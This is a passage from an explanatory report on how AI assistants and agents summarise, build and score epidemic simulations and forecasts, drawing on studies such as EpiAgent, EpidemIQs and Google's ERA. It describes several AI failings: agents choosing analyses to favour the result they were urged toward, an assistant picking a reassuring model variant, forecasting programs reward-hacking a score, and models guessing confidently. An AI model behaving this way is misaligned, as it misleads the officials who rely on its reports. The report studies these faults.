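A related fault persists in more recent models. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a rewritten text sounds more or less certain than the original. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged each pair without being told which text was the original. On 240 pairs, its judgements agreed with human readers' average judgement better than a typical individual reader's did.

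The table shows the percentage of texts that became more or less certain when three larger models rewrote single scientific findings in the style of a newspaper report.

| Model | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 20 |

Journalists changed the certainty of the same findings in 24 per cent of cases, although the comparison is rough because they were doing a different job. GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, so models do not all err in the same direction. Excessive caution can also mislead. If an assistant hedged the well-supported finding that a variant would raise admissions, an official might ignore the first signs of such a variant.

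In a test on 500 whole abstracts, five mostly smaller models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 per cent of claims, and they raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues have not yet checked this version of their method thoroughly against human judgement.

Repeated rewriting can make claims sound even more certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20 per cent became more certain after one round and 40 per cent after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. If one agent runs the simulation, a second writes a technical report and a third writes the summary, both writing agents should therefore work from the original output instead of the previous agent's text.

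Setting a model's temperature to 0, which makes its choice of words as predictable as possible, has had mixed results. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend it because it greatly reduced broad conclusions, but Belem and colleagues found that it caused more changes in certainty. The two studies measured different faults in different models, so a developer cannot assume that a low temperature makes summaries safer.

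Belem and colleagues also told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the share of changed texts from 64 to 42 per cent for news-style rewriting and from 51 to 40 per cent for paraphrasing. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty, but this does not help a reader whose summary is wrong.

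Summaries of simulations would be more reliable if ordinary software copied the scenario, range and time horizon into fixed places and the language model wrote only the explanation around them. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that AI tools for summarising research should report how much they removed and how easily a reader can recover it. In the invented case, the tool could state that its summary of the worst scenario omits three others and link to the full table.

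### How confident users think the model is

A reader also has to judge whether the assistant's answer is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned internally to its answer. The 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

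When people read the models' usual explanations, they generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers to the exam questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with only about 59 to 60 per cent for people's confidence and 50 per cent for guessing. In the exam experiments, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the others.

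The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but were no better at spotting wrong answers. This is a concern for the layered report on winter admissions, although much of that report's length comes from conditions and limits, while the explanations in the experiment mostly argued for an answer.

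An explanation's wording helped people judge the model's answers more than its length did. Some explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses where this wording matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most of them lacked the knowledge to correct the model.

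Matching a model's wording to its confidence works only if that confidence is accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, so wording that matched their confidence would pass the overconfidence on to the reader. Training on human ratings may be partly responsible for the overconfidence, since people tend to prefer long, confident answers.

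### Doubt about the answer and uncertainty about the world

Applying this remedy to simulations raises a further problem, because an assistant can rightly be sure of its answer even when the answer describes something very uncertain.

Suppose the official in the invented region asks what the second model gives if a variant arrives. The assistant reads the output file and reports a peak of 900 to 2,200 admissions a week. It can be almost certain that it has reported the file correctly, and would probably give the same range if asked 20 times. But nobody knows whether a variant will arrive or whether protection will fade, and even if both happen, the peak could fall outside the range. If the assistant based its wording on its confidence in its answer, it would begin with "I am sure", and the official might conclude that the winter is predictable.

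The assistant could instead write:

The range of 900 to 2,200 matches the model's output file, but it is a poor forecast for this winter because it is based on the assumptions that a variant arrives and that protection fades by December.

An assistant can also be unsure of a number that is already known. Hospitals have an exact count of the people they admitted in the worst week of last winter, but an assistant that relies on memory or a badly scanned table may get it wrong. It should remove that doubt by checking the hospital records, but rechecking the simulation's output file would not make next winter any more predictable.

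*Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes the probability that a model gives a particular response from the probability it reports for an event. For example, when asked for the chance that a fair coin lands heads, a good model should answer "50 per cent" with a probability close to 100 per cent.

The terminology in AI research adds to the confusion between a model's uncertainty and a simulation's. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) applies "uncertainty" to the whole range of answers a model might give, and "confidence" to the model's belief in one of them. Both terms concern the model's answers, so a good score on a test of either does not show that an assistant can report a simulation's uncertainty.

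The assistant's doubt and the simulation's uncertainty sometimes overlap. If the assistant wrote the epidemic model, a coding error could make the projected admissions wrong. This risk adds to the uncertainty about winter admissions, but the assistant should report it separately, because a programmer can look for the error now, while nobody can yet check whether a variant will arrive.

Consistent answers are especially misleading when a probability has little evidence behind it. If an official presses for the chance of a variant, a model might answer "30 per cent" every time, but repeating the number would not make it better supported. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* that the usual methods of asking models about uncertainty can fail in such cases. They propose prompts based on imprecise probabilities, which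 allow a range instead of a single value. An answer of "somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent" would at least show the official that the evidence is too weak to support a precise figure.

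## AI agents that build and run epidemic simulators

AI agents now build epidemic models as well as summarize their results, and a carefully worded summary is of little use if the model is wrong. An agent is a language model that plans a task, writes and runs code, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Researchers have built agents that turn a written scenario into a working epidemic simulator, or a question into a finished manuscript, for very little money. Because each model costs so little, an assistant could build many different ones, which could help with structural uncertainty. But the systems built so far mostly produce one model, with uncertainty bands that assume its structure is right.

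### From a written scenario to a fitted model

Datta, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, EpiAgent, in *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling*. Their main example comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub and has six scenarios, which combine three vaccination policies with two rates at which the virus escapes immunity. EpiAgent works in six steps:

1. It searches epidemiology textbooks for passages that bear on the scenario and adds them to its instructions.
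2. A language model draws a flow graph, in which each compartment is a node and each arrow is a way for people to move between compartments.
3. Software rejects graphs with impossible arrows, such as one from susceptible straight to recovered. A language model then checks that the graph fits the scenario and that every arrow has a justification. If the graph fails, the first model redraws it.
4. A stronger language model turns the graph into equations and code, and repairs the code if it crashes.
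5. An optimiser adjusts the parameters until simulated infections and deaths are close to the recorded ones.
6. Further checks look for negative numbers of people, a population that grows or shrinks by mistake, and scenarios that differ in the wrong direction. If they find any, EpiAgent revises the model.

Errors are easier to find in a graph than in code. When the researchers skipped the graph and asked for code directly, the language model often wrote code that left out compartments or allowed people to die after they had recovered. Without the textbook passages, it tended to draw a basic graph that omitted mechanisms such as waning immunity.

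Datta and colleagues also removed the graph checks, and found that wrong graphs led to wrong projections in over 87 per cent of cases. This figure counts only cases in which the graph was already wrong, so it is not the failure rate of the unchecked system. The remaining cases, under 13 per cent, are more worrying in one respect, because their projections looked right and nobody would have had a reason to inspect the graph.

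### Wrong models that fit well

A wrong graph can produce a plausible curve because the optimiser only reduces the gap between the simulation and the data. If a mechanism is missing, the optimiser can often compensate by changing another mechanism's parameters.

Suppose immunity to a disease lasts a year on average, but the graph has no arrow from recovered back to susceptible. In the first few weeks, few people have lost immunity, so the model can fit data from that period about as well as a correct one. If the reproduction number is 2, the faulty model predicts that the disease will die out after one wave, while the correct model predicts that it will keep circulating, with annual infections eventually equal to about half the population.

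Some structural errors matter much less. Datta and colleagues show a simulator that fits well but calculates deaths as a fraction of recoveries, which they call invalid. But in that code, recoveries are a fixed share of infectious people, so the equation amounts to a constant death rate and would barely change a projection. An assistant can find out how much an error matters by correcting the equation, refitting the model and comparing the results.

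The more flexible a model is, the more closely it can follow a past curve even if its mechanisms are wrong. When EpiAgent let transmission and recovery rates vary over time, its average error for the whole United States fell by about 80 per cent, and adding a neural network reduced it by about 90 per cent. EpiAgent sensibly keeps the rates constant unless there is a reason to vary them.

Testing a model on data that the optimiser did not use is a good way to expose hidden errors. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for France in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*. They fitted several models to total COVID-19 hospital admissions and held back the figures for each age group. A model that kept the pre-pandemic pattern of contact between age groups came within about 2 per cent of the total, but it overestimated admissions by 24 per cent among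 adults under 65 and underestimated them by 10 per cent among older people. The close fit to the total would have misled anybody planning care for older patients.

### What the graph checks miss

A graph that passes EpiAgent's checks breaks none of the rules, but it may still be wrong. In one example, the checking model approved a graph but listed several simplifications. In the graph, vaccinated people could not catch the disease, and there was no hospital compartment even though the scenarios required estimates of hospital admissions. An assistant could include these notes in its report's list of omissions instead of leaving them in a log.

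The rules can also be wrong. Datta and colleagues give vaccinated to exposed as an example of an invalid transition, but vaccinated people do catch COVID-19, and models commonly include that transition to represent this. If the checks always remove the transition, all the models that pass will probably share the same error.

EpiAgent's projections had more infections when immune escape was higher and fewer when more people were eligible for boosters. Datta and colleagues point out that nobody programmed these patterns by hand. But the checks flag simulators whose scenarios differ in an unexpected direction, so simulators partly have to show these patterns to pass. The patterns show that the simulator follows the scenario, but they aren't independent evidence that boosters reduce infections.

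### Uncertainty bands around one structure

In a second case study, EpiAgent built an existing type of model in which people's movements affect transmission, and fitted it to weekly COVID-19 deaths. It then varied the parameters around their fitted values, ran the model for each set and plotted 50 and 80 per cent intervals. These intervals include some parameter uncertainty but leave out structural uncertainty, because every run uses the same equations. Datta and colleagues do not report the intervals' coverage.

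Running several verified model structures would show some of the uncertainty that a single structure misses. In the invented region, if a variant arrives, the median peak is twice as high in the model with fading protection as in the model with lasting protection. Varying the parameters of the lasting-protection model would not reveal this difference. An agent that built and fitted both models could report the difference and explain that it comes from the assumption about whether protection fades.

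EpiAgent would need some changes to produce a forecast range that covers different model structures. It returns the first model that passes the checks and fits well enough, and it starts with the language model's temperature at 0, so repeated runs would tend to produce similar graphs. A developer could ask it for alternative graphs, for example with and without waning immunity, and fit each one separately. The combined range would still probably be too narrow, because all the graphs would be based on the same textbooks, rules and data.

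### From a question to a manuscript

*EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a question, searches the literature, designs and runs a model, analyses the output and writes a scientific paper. It simulates epidemics on contact networks, in which people can infect only those they are linked to. An average run took 20 minutes and cost $1.57. The researchers estimate that a person would need about 38 hours to do the same work.

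EpidemIQs attempted five questions, 20 times each. All 100 runs produced a complete manuscript, but only 79 per cent on average were successful, meaning that experts judged the conclusion correct and supported by the simulations. The failed manuscripts had the same sections and polish as the successful ones. The success rate was lowest, at 65 per cent, for a question about networks whose links change over time, which the simulation software could not handle. EpidemIQs used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so a system built on a current model would probably fail less often.

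In one failure, an agent wrote its own simulator for the changing network but updated people's states in the wrong order, so the first infected people recovered too early and the outbreak was too small. A second agent noticed that the result did not match the theory, but it attributed the difference to the changing links and treated a coding error as a scientific finding.

The sample papers report uncertainty, mostly from chance. The system repeated simulations between 50 and 1,000 times with the same parameters and network, and some papers plot the middle 90 per cent of the results. Like EpiAgent's bands, these ranges don't show whether the model is right.

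The agents also handled chance inconsistently. In a paper on vaccination, theory predicted that vaccinating 75 per cent of people at random would prevent an epidemic, but the simulation showed no outbreak at 65 per cent either. The analysing agent suggested that the infection had died out by luck and recommended more runs to estimate how often that happens. This caveat would have been sensible if another agent had not already run that case 100 times. The analysing agent also reported that about 4 per cent of people caught the disease under a different policy, when the correct figure was 29 per cent. It had probably confused the peak with the total.

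A test on real data shows the structural problem more clearly. Samaei and colleagues gave EpidemIQs daily records of a 1978 influenza outbreak at an English boarding school, where 512 of 763 pupils fell ill, and told it to match both the number of pupils in bed each day and the final total. It built a network of four dormitories and reproduced the shape of the daily curve well. But its model infected 87 per cent of the pupils instead of 67 per cent, or about 150 too many, an error that a summary of the daily fit alone would have hidden. The researchers attribute this error to a known limitation of fixed networks.

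Human experts and a language model rated the papers on clarity, relevance, technical soundness, experimental rigour and limitations. The human experts gave an average of about 8 out of 10 and the language model about 9. The graders did not score how well the papers handled uncertainty. The limitations criterion comes closest, but it covers only whether a paper discusses its limits accurately, and a paper can do that and still give intervals that are far too narrow.

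Samaei and colleagues think that running several types of model in parallel in future could reduce uncertainty in the results. This might well improve accuracy, but if two defensible models of the school gave 67 and 87 per cent infected, a reader who saw both should be less certain than one who saw only one of them.

### Comparing simulators by their mechanisms

*Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) describes MechSim, a system that starts with several existing simulators. MechSim lists each simulator's assumptions and draws a graph of its mechanisms. It then changes a parameter or an assumption, reruns the simulator and measures how much the average result changes. A language model uses these tests to explain why the simulators disagree and to recommend a policy or a simulator. The layered report on winter admissions depends on a test of this kind.

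In the COVID-19 experiments, MechSim had six compartment models, and a more detailed simulator stood in for the real world. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 82 per cent of MechSim's top three policies were among those that worked best in the detailed simulator, compared with 71 per cent for the best alternative method. This is encouraging for choosing between policies, but the detailed simulator was also a compartment model, so the test cannot show how MechSim performs when all its models leave out something important about the real world.

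Yang and colleagues scored the rankings, the forecast error of the recommended simulator and the quality of the explanations, but did not measure the coverage of any interval. MechSim can also discard useful information at the last step, when it recommends a simulator. If one simulator projects 700 admissions and another 1,400, recommending the first may be reasonable, but the official still needs to know about the second projection.

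### Language models as simulated people

Other researchers use language models inside the simulation to decide how people behave. In *The Epi-LLM Framework*, Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues (2026) simulated a 15-day outbreak in which a language model decided each day whether each person would quarantine. The model first read about the person's health and beliefs, illness among their contacts, and their points in a game that rewarded staying active. The beliefs came from a survey of people who had played the game at a university in Baghdad.

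The researchers simulated the outbreak with four language models, using the same instructions for each. All four runs had a lower peak than a simulation without quarantine, but their curves differed. People stayed in quarantine longer in the Llama 3 70B run, which had the fewest infections, while the Nemotron 120B run had a higher peak.

Using a language model to simulate how people respond to an epidemic adds a new source of structural uncertainty. A modeller normally writes down a rule for this response, for example that contacts fall by a fifth when cases double, and others can criticise it. With a language model, the rule is implicit, and replacing the model changes the rule. An assistant that simulates people this way should list the language model as one of its assumptions and repeat the simulation with other language models.

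The size of this effect is unclear because Ferencz and colleagues ran each language model only once in the main comparison. Some of the differences could be due to chance, especially for Nemotron. When the researchers repeated its decisions under identical conditions, its consistency score was about 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The instructions may also matter. The epidemics were almost the same whether the simulated people were told they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom, but all four differed from the epidemic with no country named.

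The French study gives better evidence that this approach can work. Mao and colleagues asked three language models which of their usual contacts people would keep as the epidemic and the restrictions changed. They then used GPT-4o mini's answers to forecast hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead in autumn 2020. The forecasts' 95 per cent intervals contained 96.2 per cent of outcomes, compared with 71 to 83 per cent for the other methods.

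The forecasts had excellent coverage, capturing 50 of 52 outcomes, but this is a small sample from overlapping forecasts of a single wave. The language model may have learned during training how French people behaved in 2020, although the researchers hid the dates and the name of the disease. The forecasts also assumed that restrictions would stay the same. When the government tightened them, the simulated people had about 50 per cent more contacts by the fourth week than they did when the model was given the new rules.

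The intervals also exclude uncertainty from the choice of language model. During the second lockdown, the average number of daily contacts ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across the three models. Mao and colleagues rescaled contacts to fit past admissions, which removes part of that difference, but they leave the effect of the remaining difference on the forecasts to future work.

### Reporting many variants, or only one

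At EpidemIQs' price, 100 complete studies would cost about $157. An assistant could therefore build 100 versions of a model and report how much their results vary, but it could also report only the version its user likes best.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents the same data and hypothesis and let each choose its own analysis. They did this with three datasets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Another AI system checked all 4,946 runs and accepted 67 per cent. In a dataset on television news and political views, even the accepted analyses differed on whether the effect was positive or negative.

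Agents encouraged to search for an analysis that supported the hypothesis produced supporting analyses more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The checker rejected 57 per cent of the analyses from agents told to search hard for support, compared with 23 per cent under neutral instructions, but the analyses it accepted still leaned towards the result the instructions favoured. An official who asks an assistant to "show that the hospitals will cope" may get a sound-looking model that does so.

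*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data and disagreed much as human teams do. Both experiments tested hypotheses on existing data. Agents simulating next winter probably have even more room for choice, because no data yet exist to rule out a bad model.

Suppose an assistant builds 100 variants of the winter model. The median peak is 700 admissions a week, and about two-thirds of the peaks fall between 470 and 1,050. If the logarithms of the peaks follow a bell curve, about 35 variants stay below the region's capacity of 600, and the lowest peaks at about 250. An assistant looking for a reassuring model could choose any of those 35 or so, and each might pass a code inspection.

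Reporting all 100 variants is much better, but the assistant should not present the 65 that exceed capacity as a 65 per cent chance of a shortage, because it could change that percentage by adding more variants in which protection lasts. It should report the range and explain which assumptions separate the variants above 600 from those below.

The range also depends on what the assistant thought to vary. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from the analyses by Bertran and colleagues did not fit the fixed list of categories used to classify them. In one example, a choice missing from the list changed the conclusion. An agent that varies only the items on a prepared list could make the same mistake in every run. Asking different language models to propose the variants might help, since the agents in Bertran and colleagues' study made systematically different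 analytic choices depending on the model.

Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions given to AI analysts along with the code and data. For a simulation, the assistant should also set the rules for rejecting model variants before it sees their projections, and ordinary software should record every run. The official could then see, for example, that the assistant built 100 variants and rejected 20 for breaking a stated rule, and check that it did not reject them for predicting a shortage.

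## Google's ERA: forecasting software written by AI

An assistant that builds 100 versions of a model needs a way to choose between them. If outcomes arrive every week, it can score the versions and keep the best. Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) does this with thousands of forecasting programs written by a language model. Its forecasts of US hospital admissions for influenza in the winter of 2025/26 were among the most accurate of the season. But ERA's earlier success, on COVID-19 data from the winter before, came largely from information that no forecaster had at the time.

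### How the search works

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) introduced ERA in a preprint, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, which *Nature* published in 2026. The user supplies the data, a description of the task and a rule for scoring the results. ERA then repeats three steps:

1. It picks one of the programs it already has.
2. A language model reads that program and its score, and writes a new version.
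3. ERA runs the new version, scores it and adds it to the collection.

The programs form a family tree, because each new one has a parent. If ERA always picked the best program as the parent, it could get stuck making small changes to one idea. It therefore picks the program with the highest value of:

rank + (1 ÷ number of programs) × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this program)

Rank runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, and a program's visits are 1 plus the number of its descendants. With 100 programs and 400 visits in total, the best program might have 39 visits, so it scores 1 + 0.2/40 = 1.005. A program with a rank of 0.95 and a single visit scores 0.95 + 0.2/2 = 1.05, so ERA works on that one next. This lets the search return to a neglected idea when the leading one stops improving.

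For COVID-19, each search produced 2,000 programs, judged by the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalises intervals for being wide and for missing the actual outcome. Aygün and colleagues gave ERA short descriptions of eight models that teams had submitted to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC runs. ERA wrote its own version of each, and six of the eight scored better than the originals. The researchers then had a language model compare the eight in pairs and told ERA to combine the best parts of each pair. Of the 26 hybrids, 11 scored better than both models they came from. These often combined averages from past seasons with a model of recent trends.

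These comparisons are less impressive than they sound because they cover only three forecast dates in April 2025. Aygün and colleagues count 14 strategies that beat the CDC's ensemble on those dates, but with more than 30 candidates, luck could have put several ahead. One of *Nature*'s referees pointed out in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) that the CDC's ensemble had outperformed ERA's main entry over the same three weeks.

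How much the search helps also depends on the language model. Aygün and colleagues compared the search with asking the model for many independent programs and keeping the best. On a flu forecasting task, the search lowered the WIS from 92.4 to 72.7 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 85.0 to 84.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference within the usual variation between runs.

### The result for 2024/25

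In the main test, ERA replayed the 2024/25 COVID-19 season. For each forecast period, it searched for a program that did well on the preceding six weeks, then used it to forecast hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. ERA's mean WIS was 25.9, against 29.1 for the CDC's ensemble, an improvement of 11 per cent. The ensemble combines forecasts from many expert teams, so this looked like a large step forward.

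However, ERA used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, near the end of the season. Hospitals often report late or correct their figures, so the latest count available to a forecaster can be badly wrong. Suppose a state's hospitals have reported 60 admissions for the past week by the forecast date, and later reports raise the total to 100. The next week has 105. A program that uses the latest count as its forecast for the next week is off by 45 in real time, but by only 5 when run months later on the corrected data.

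Researchers call this information leakage, meaning that the test gives a model information it would not have in real use. A proper hindcast avoids it by forecasting a past period with only the data available at the time. Aygün and colleagues disclosed in their methods that they had ignored the difference between the two sets of data. The referees did not mention data revisions in their reports, but one asked for charts of the forecasts where ERA had gained most, to check that the gains were not just luck from low, flat predictions in a quiet period.

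### How much the corrected data helped

Bracher and Funk (2026) measured the effect in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*. The first clues were in the paper's own supplementary charts, where the CDC ensemble's forecasts repeatedly started from a different level than the corrected data, especially in Washington DC and Puerto Rico. Another clue was that 28 per cent of ERA's advantage came from a single forecast date, 28 December 2024, during the holidays, when reporting is especially unreliable.

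Aygün and colleagues shared their forecasts, which Bracher and Funk sorted by how much the latest available count later changed. A ratio below 1 in the table means ERA had a better WIS than the CDC's ensemble.

| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS ÷ ensemble's WIS | Ratio for this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 5% | 21% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
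| 5 to 10% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10 to 25% | 22% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

ERA and the ensemble performed equally well where revisions barely changed the count, but ERA was 31 per cent better where the count changed by more than a quarter. The nine largest revisions, out of 1,430 combinations of state and week, account for 20 per cent of ERA's total advantage. In those nine cases, the mean WIS was 189 for the ensemble and 88 for ERA.

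Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the whole improvement. The middle rows fit that conclusion less well, because ERA was 8 per cent better where the count changed by only 1 to 5 per cent, which seems a lot for such small corrections. Earlier weeks' counts may have changed too, or ERA may have had a small real advantage. Sorting the forecasts by the change in admissions instead of the percentage change gives stronger support for leakage. ERA was only 2 per cent better on the 61 per cent of forecasts where the latest count changed by 10 admissions or fewer. Rerunning the search on the data as they stood on each date would be the cleanest check.

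Bracher and Funk acknowledge that even a tie with the CDC's ensemble is a good result for AI-written software. But leakage can also distort a program's stated uncertainty. A real-time forecaster has to widen the range to allow for errors in the latest count, and a program can't learn to do this from corrected data. The referee who had asked for the charts thought the clearest advantage of the AI-written models was that their ranges were narrower but still usually contained the outcome. Some of that narrowness may have come from the corrected data, in which case the ranges could be too narrow in real use.

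Forecasters can account for revisions by estimating what the latest counts will be after corrections, which is called nowcasting. The German project that Schienle describes did this before forecasting. It generally worked well, although some models overestimated the counts for early January because of the Christmas break. An AI science assistant should at least save a dated copy of its data with every forecast, so that someone can later repeat the test fairly.

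The same problem can affect much longer projections. Testing a population model from 1990 onward is too easy if the test uses today's estimates of 1990 fertility, because censuses and surveys have since corrected the figures demographers had then.

### A season of real-time forecasts

Google avoided the problem in 2025/26 by forecasting before anybody knew the outcomes, so neither revised data nor a language model's memory of the season could improve the results. From November 2025 it submitted weekly flu forecasts for every US state, and it later added COVID-19 and RSV. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that Google's forecasts consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for all three diseases. Google had also revised the method to combine several AI-written models into an ensemble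 instead of selecting one program.

This result is much better evidence about what ERA can do now, but it does not support the claim about 2024/25, because the method and the season were both different.

The early reports came from people close to the project. In a blog post, Google Research (2026) said its forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, who runs those leaderboards, consulted on the project and co-wrote the paper. RSV had no public leaderboard, so Google relied on its own analysis.

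The CDC's own assessment of the flu forecasts is therefore valuable. *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (CDC, 2026), published on 30 September 2026, ranked the CDC's ensemble 7th of 39 models. The same day, Shamsi (2026), who helps lead the project at Google, announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's model had come first.

Finishing first in one season is strong evidence that a model is among the best, but weaker evidence that it is the best. If seven leading models were equally good, each would have a one in seven chance of finishing first. In the review by Hines and colleagues, models' performance varied from season to season, so one 7th-place finish does not show that the CDC's ensemble is a poor choice.

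The result counts against the worry that models from a single AI system share too many errors to be worth combining. Martinson and colleagues describe their models as methodologically diverse, and the combined models were competitive with those from dozens of separate teams. But all these models start from the same recent counts and forecast only four weeks ahead, which leaves little time for a wrong assumption about immunity or behaviour to matter, so the worry remains for longer projections.

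Turning points are difficult to forecast even a few weeks ahead. National flu admissions peaked in the week ending 27 December 2025, at more than 40,000. The CDC ensemble's 50 and 95 per cent intervals missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. During the season, the CDC noted in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) that accuracy had declined when admissions were changing rapidly. A good average over 26 weeks can hide such misses because most weeks are easier to forecast.

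### Scoring on a log scale

A search through thousands of programs can also find some that score better without producing more useful forecasts, a problem called reward hacking. One of *Nature*'s referees raised it as a general risk of systems like ERA. In retrospective experiments, Martinson and colleagues found that optimising a score on a logarithmic scale prevented it.

The ordinary WIS probably invites two kinds of exploitation. It counts errors in numbers of patients, so large states dominate the average, and a search can improve the total by sacrificing small ones. Suppose a large state has 2,000 admissions and a small one has 20, and two programs make these forecasts:

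| | Large state | Small state | Total error | Total error on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual admissions | 2,000 | 20 | | |
| Program A | 2,200 | 22 | 202 | 0.19 |
| Program B | 2,180 | 40 | 200 | 0.78 |

Program B scores better on the ordinary scale, although its forecast for the small state is twice the true figure. On a log scale, the error is the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, so a 10 per cent overestimate adds the same error in both states, and Program A scores much better.

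The second opportunity, which the referee worried about, is for a program to predict a low, constant number with a narrow range. This can do well on the ordinary scale when there are few admissions, and missing the start of a wave in a small state adds little to the penalty. The log scale penalises such misses more heavily. It also penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same number. If 1,000 people are admitted, forecasts of 500 and 1,500 are equally wrong on the ordinary scale, but on the log scale the errors are 0.69 and 0.41.

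A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would submit the same intervals under either scale, because taking logarithms preserves the order of values. But every real program makes errors, and the scale determines how heavily the search penalizes each one.

On the log scale, a 10 per cent error counts the same in a week with 40,000 admissions, where it means 4,000 patients, as in a week with 1,000, where it means 100. A hospital manager cares far more about the first error. Google's leaderboard results also used the log scale, so they don't directly measure the errors that matter most to that manager. An assistant that chooses models by their log score should separately report how many patients the chosen model was off by in the busiest weeks.

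Martinson and colleagues added another safeguard, an automated judge that checks whether each program still follows the scientific theory it is meant to implement. Without this check, a search that starts with an epidemic model could gradually turn it into a curve fit that keeps only the names of the compartments. This might not harm a four-week forecast, but a projection of what would happen if immunity faded requires compartments that still represent the groups they are named after.

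### Why the method does not extend to long ranges

ERA works because it gets feedback quickly. Each program is scored on up to 1,248 forecasts, covering six weekly forecast dates, 52 places and four horizons. These forecasts are far from independent, but new outcomes arrive every week, so a program that did well by luck soon drops down the ranking.

A search over long-range models would have much less data to test programs against. Suppose it scores each program on whether it correctly predicts, for each of ten winters, if that winter will be worse than the one before. A program that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so among 2,000 such programs, about two would have a perfect record. An assistant could present one of these to an official as a model that has never been wrong.

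Loopholes in the score would also take longer to notice. Somebody can spot a weekly forecasting model's odd forecasts within a month, but a model that scores well on five-year projections because of a loophole could be in use for years before anybody found out.

The 2024/25 programs had another limitation, which more data would not fix. Their only inputs were past admissions and each place's population, so they could forecast but could not estimate how a change in vaccine uptake or a new variant would affect admissions. In principle, search could also produce scenario models if someone could specify the score to maximise. The evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub shows how hard that is, because the organisers first had to work out which scenarios had come close to reality.

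Simulated epidemics are one way to get more examples. Influpaint forecasts flu using a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. It treats a flu season as an image, with places along one side and weeks along the other, and fills in the weeks that have not happened yet. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) trained it partly on simulated seasons from the Flu Scenario Modeling Hub, as they describe in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*. Its forecasts for 2024/25 were accurate but somewhat overconfident.

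Simulated seasons can give a model many more epidemics to learn from than the historical record contains. But if all the simulators leave out the same mechanism, a model trained on them will probably leave it out too, and its ranges will be too narrow. This is only one possible cause of Influpaint's overconfidence.

Good short-range forecasts can still improve long-range decisions. In the invented region, the plan to open extra hospital places when admissions reach a trigger could fail if the places opened after the peak. The hospitals could open them earlier if the official acted on a four-week forecast instead. But the CDC ensemble's intervals missed a sharp rise even at this range, so the assistant should also test the plan with forecasts that miss the start of the wave.

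## Training a model to state its uncertainty

The scores that guided ERA's search favoured programs whose ranges reflected the real uncertainty. Developers can use similar scores to train the language model that writes an assistant's reports. This may work better than instructions, since telling models to avoid inaccuracies often led them to make broader claims in their summaries. But scoring a model's statement requires an outcome to compare it with, and a projection for 2060 has none yet.

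Most of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, and software gives each one a score, called a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make responses with high rewards more likely.

### Why grading only for correct answers favours guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state falsehoods confidently partly because benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model whose best answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and gets nothing for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded answers this way. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave a different wrong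 date in each of three attempts.

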